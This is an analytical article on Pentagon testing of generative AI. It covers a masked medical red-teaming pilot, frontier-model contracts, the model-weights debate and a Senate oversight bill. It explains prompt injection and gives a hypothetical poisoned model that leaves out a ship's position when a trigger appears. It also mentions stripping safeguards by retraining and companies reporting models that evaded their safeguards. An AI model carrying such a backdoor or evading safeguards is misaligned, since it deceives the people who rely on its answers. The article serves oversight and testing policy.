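When Vincent asked which models the team had used, the spokesperson said the models' identities "were masked to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". Masking is good practice during a test, because a doctor who uses one company's chatbot at home might forgive its mistakes or probe a rival's model harder.

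But Vincent asked after the exercise had ended, when disclosure could no longer influence the participants. Officials may have worried that people would read a rough pilot's results as a ranking, or that companies would refuse to take part in the next one, though the spokesperson gave neither reason. Because the models were not named, a hospital choosing software could not tell whether its supplier's model was one of the three, and outside researchers could not repeat the tests or check whether a later version had fixed the faults. The CDAO could have reduced these problems without naming any company by publishing separate results for models A, B and C.

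### The datasets and the playbook

The CDAO said the exercise would produce benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. Johnson called the programme an "essential pathfinder for generating a mass of testing data". Suppose a participant finds that a summary of a fictional patient's notes leaves out a penicillin allergy. To turn this finding into a test question, a reviewer confirms the mistake and writes down what a correct summary must include. Testers can then give the same notes to any new model and check whether the allergy appears.

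A dataset made only from findings would be misleading, because it would contain only questions that the three original models got wrong. Different models tend to fail on different questions. In the study by Chang and colleagues, 178 of the 376 prompts drew an inappropriate answer from at least one version of ChatGPT, but only 12 did so from all four. A new model could therefore do well on the original models' failures and still make just as many mistakes on other questions. Keeping the prompts that the models handled well, as Chang and colleagues did, would address this. Those prompts also show when an update makes a model worse. In their study, 81 prompts got an appropriate answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version.

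No medical benchmark dataset from the exercise appears to have become public by December 2026, though the CDAO may be keeping one private as a holdout dataset. The playbook does not appear to be public either, and the CDAO would have less reason to withhold it. The spokesperson told Vincent that the playbook would enable other parts of the department to run their own crowdsourced red-teaming, and the office had asked its bounty vendor for something similar in 2023. A list on the CDAO's blog that runs to August 2025 mentions neither the playbook nor another exercise.

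Some of the work continued. In August 2025 the Defense Health Agency's chief data and analytics officer, Jesus Caban, spoke about red-teaming generative AI for military medicine at a research symposium in Florida, according to a photo caption in DVIDS's *MHSRS 2025* (2025). In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, slides posted the following month, Johnson (2025) still listed crowdsourcing as one of his office's three approaches, alongside automation and work across disciplines. The slides mention red-teaming of frontier AI but no further CAIRT exercise.

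In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still described the source of the 800 findings as a "yet-unpublished study". By 2026 the CDAO's list of projects included a playbook, but it was for building and deploying AI agents.

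## What would officials say about testing the frontier models they bought?

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Officials presented the speed of the purchase as an achievement. The announcement did not mention any testing of the models.

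Vincent asked the office what it had done before the awards to show that the models could be trusted for military uses, and published the reply on 4 August in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An unnamed defence official wrote that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping. The official added that the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and that its use of AI would comply with security policies and executive orders. The official did not name any test, result or evaluator.

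The official declined to add anything when Vincent sent follow-up questions, and would not say directly whether the CDAO had placed any orders yet. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department would pay only as it ordered work. If it had ordered nothing by August, it still had time to test the models before the work began.

### Shanahan on what the department could have said

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first chief of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that merged into the CDAO. He told Vincent that in that job he had kept sensitive details of testing to himself but felt he owed people some account of it. He thought the official had missed an easy opportunity to say that risk management includes testing, and that the CDAO would work with the four companies to understand how they had tested and red-teamed their models.

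The contracts support him on this point. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of documents the site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to brief the department on how their models performed, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in tabletop exercises. The government blacked out many passages before releasing the documents but left in these commitments, so it evidently did not consider them secret.

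Shanahan was happy for the department to experiment with the models, telling Vincent, "Play around with it." But he expected some staff to use them for intelligence analysis and operational plans, where mistakes would have serious consequences. For operational use, he wanted the companies to share their internal tests and benchmarks, and the government to be able to run its own tests.

The company and the department would each find things the other would miss. A company knows how it trained its model and which faults it has already tried to fix. The department knows its own missions and jargon, and has no product to sell. For example, a company might show that its model almost never helps a user build a bomb, but an intelligence analyst also needs to know whether the model confuses two army units with similar names.

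### Why model weights matter

Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds to a prompt. That would be "a big deal", he said, because the government could then do much more than with access to the model alone.

Without the weights, testers usually send prompts to a company's service and read the replies. If they have the weights, they can run the model on government computers, where the company cannot see the prompts. They can keep a fixed copy, so that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

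An Anthropic official told Vincent, "we do not share our model weights," but gave no reason. An AI company has an obvious reason not to share them, since anyone with a copy could run the model without paying for it. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to her questions.

The Anthropic official gave no details of any testing with or for the department, and pointed instead to the company's "rigorous safety testing", its certification under an international AI standard, and public leaderboards on which its Claude models did well. The certification covers how a company manages AI and cannot show whether a model is good enough for a particular military task.

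The official also said that Claude was the model most resistant to prompt injection, an attack that uses crafted text to trick a model into doing something its operator does not want. The following month, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, said he expected a solution to problems of this kind in "three-ish years", as Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025). Both statements can be true, because even the most resistant model may be too easy to trick if it is used to read email from strangers and act on it.

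Besides the weights, testers need to know a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives it), and they need to hear about any changes to it, because a company can change the prompt without touching the weights. Shortly before Vincent's August story, xAI's Grok had publicly praised Adolf Hitler. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer whom Vincent interviewed, attributed this to a change in the system prompt.

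### Khlaaf's case for independent assessment

Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and used to work on safety at OpenAI. Unlike Shanahan, she argued that testing should come before experiments as well as before operational use.

Khlaaf said that under a long-standing rule for military and safety-critical systems, someone independent must check the maker's claims. The check should establish that the system is secure and fit for its purpose, and that nobody has compromised any part of its pipeline. She said such assessments usually take far longer than the department had taken over the four contracts, and concluded that it had not assessed the models properly.

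That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm. Outsiders do not know when the department began looking at the models, and it could have tested versions already on sale before signing anything. The year before, the CDAO had tried three popular models in its medical exercise, with their names masked. Khlaaf also argued from public test results that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds, but Vincent's story does not give the results or the thresholds.

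Khlaaf accepted that some research and experimental contracts might not need an assessment. She thought these did, because the CDAO had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges". Experiments could themselves do harm. If the department fine-tuned a model by training it further on military data, outsiders might be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers. An adversary might also have poisoned the model earlier by planting text on websites where AI companies collect training data.

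A poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a trigger. Suppose a model summarises intelligence reports accurately, except that when a report mentions one particular ship, it leaves out the ship's position. Testers who do not know the trigger could ask the model 10,000 questions and never see the fault.

For the same reason, Khlaaf asked too much of testing when she said it should ensure that experiments were "risk-free". The department could reduce the danger more reliably by using invented data on an isolated network, where the model would have no secrets to leak and nobody would act on its answers. The risk therefore depended largely on how the department set up its experiments, and the official could have described that setup in general terms.

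Khlaaf's last point was that small chatbot errors in office work, such as correspondence or data processing, can accumulate and eventually affect military decisions, even though staff might consider these uses safe. For example, a chatbot that miscounts the vehicles under repair could lead a planner to send a convoy that is too small.

### The case for prototyping first

The official's statement implied a reasonable argument for waiting. The department planned to tailor its approach to each mission, and testers cannot set acceptability criteria like Lugo's for a tool nobody has designed yet. A prototype gives testers a specific task, real users and realistic data.

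This argument depends on someone testing each prototype before it becomes an everyday tool. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract required the company to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of models for national security. The version of 27 February 2026, which extended the work to classified networks, has the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. It seems OpenAI had to do some testing for the department, but the public cannot tell what kind or whether anyone independent checked it.

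The first of those versions also described the models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was the department's draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A department spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. A government lawyer had told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but later withdrew the statement. A refusal rate would be a poor measure of reliability, because a model that answered every request would get a perfect score even if a third of its answers were wrong.

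Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The contracts also allowed the companies to receive benchmark datasets for the department's uses. Any questions a company trained its model on would no longer work as a holdout dataset. The officials behind MYSTIC DEPOT later asked for protection against this kind of gaming.

Three weeks after announcing contracts worth up to $800 million, the department would not tell a reporter about any completed test of the models. This does not prove that nobody had tested them, because the results may have been classified or the official may not have had permission to discuss them. But the official said that the department "will assess" the risks, which suggests that most of the work on military uses had yet to begin.

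### The cut to the operational test office

Khlaaf saw another sign of the department's priorities in its treatment of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, seven weeks before the CDAO announced the four contracts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* reports that a defence official told Vincent the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The memo therefore cut the total from 94 to 45, or by 52%.

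Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of new systems. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 49 posts, so most of the savings must have come from elsewhere, probably including the contractors whose support he also ended. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change would return the office to its legal role as an oversight body and place more trust in the armed services and combatant commands.

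A former senior defence official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that the memo did not identify who had carried out the study or explain the figure of 30. The former official questioned how the cuts would affect the testing of AI and autonomous systems, and saw a risk that the services would take shortcuts or that a shortage of testers would delay their programmes. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, warned Hegseth that the cuts were "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

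Khlaaf told Vincent that the cut "speaks for itself", but it is only indirect evidence about the four companies' models. The CDAO had bought those models, and nobody told Vincent that the operational test office had been due to test them. The cut matters more for AI inside weapons. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that the cut makes it harder to be sure such weapons will work as promised. The report also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from the makers of proprietary systems to check those systems itself, a concern close to Shanahan's about weights.

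### From prototypes to GenAI.mil

In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering. On 8 December, Michael told reporters that within days or weeks he would start giving commercial AI to some or all of the department's 3 million users. Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*, described three groups of uses: office work, intelligence analysis and warfighting (including logistics, planning and simulation).

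Michael expected people to learn to use the tools once they had them. Vincent's story contains no remark from him about testing. He did say he was having to "rebuild talent" at the CDAO, which had lost many senior leaders and technical staff. A shortage of experts would make the tools harder to test.

The department unveiled its portal, GenAI.mil, that month, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Claude had also been due to be added, but the department fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

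Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, drawing on the department's press releases, that all three models on the portal had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for cloud systems that handle sensitive but unclassified data. The authorisation covers how a system stores and processes data, so it is relevant to Khlaaf's worry about leaks, but it does not measure whether the models' answers are right.

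An official told Vincent that "we are moving at wartime speed" and that the department wanted to experiment and deploy faster than its adversaries could adapt. Officials expected staff to use ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Some of this is the low-risk work Lugo had wanted to start with, though an error in a logistics plan could matter a lot.

The department also went beyond unclassified work, announcing agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The official's answer in August 2025 had been about prototypes, but less than a year later the department was preparing for the kind of use for which Shanahan had wanted both company data and government tests.

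### The October 2026 Senate bill

Congress had already required systematic evaluation of the military's AI systems in the defence law for fiscal 2026, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision. The law also created a steering committee to write policy on evaluating future AI, but DefenseScoop (2025) reported that its remit was systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. That would exclude the models the department was about to put on GenAI.mil.

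In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed new rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, listed what the companies would have to report:

- their security practices, and who has access to their model weights
- past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took worrying actions unprompted
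- national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour in a model, within seven days of discovering that the issue is material

They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

These reports would give testers known failures to work from. But the provisions Vincent lists mainly require companies to report on themselves, which is weaker than her description of the bill as requiring the Pentagon to "continuously vet" its suppliers. None would oblige the department to run its own tests or give it the models' weights. The seven-day deadline also leaves room for delay if a company is slow to decide that a problem is material.

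The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on 8 October, and no vote on it has turned up since. Similar measures could pass as part of the annual defence bill, and Banks told the broadcaster Fox about an insider-threat reporting requirement he had worked on for that bill. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a weaker version, with guidance that companies would be free to ignore. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran.

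The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue the reporting rules. Even if it became law in December 2026, the rules would not be due until June 2027, almost two years after the CDAO announced the four contracts.
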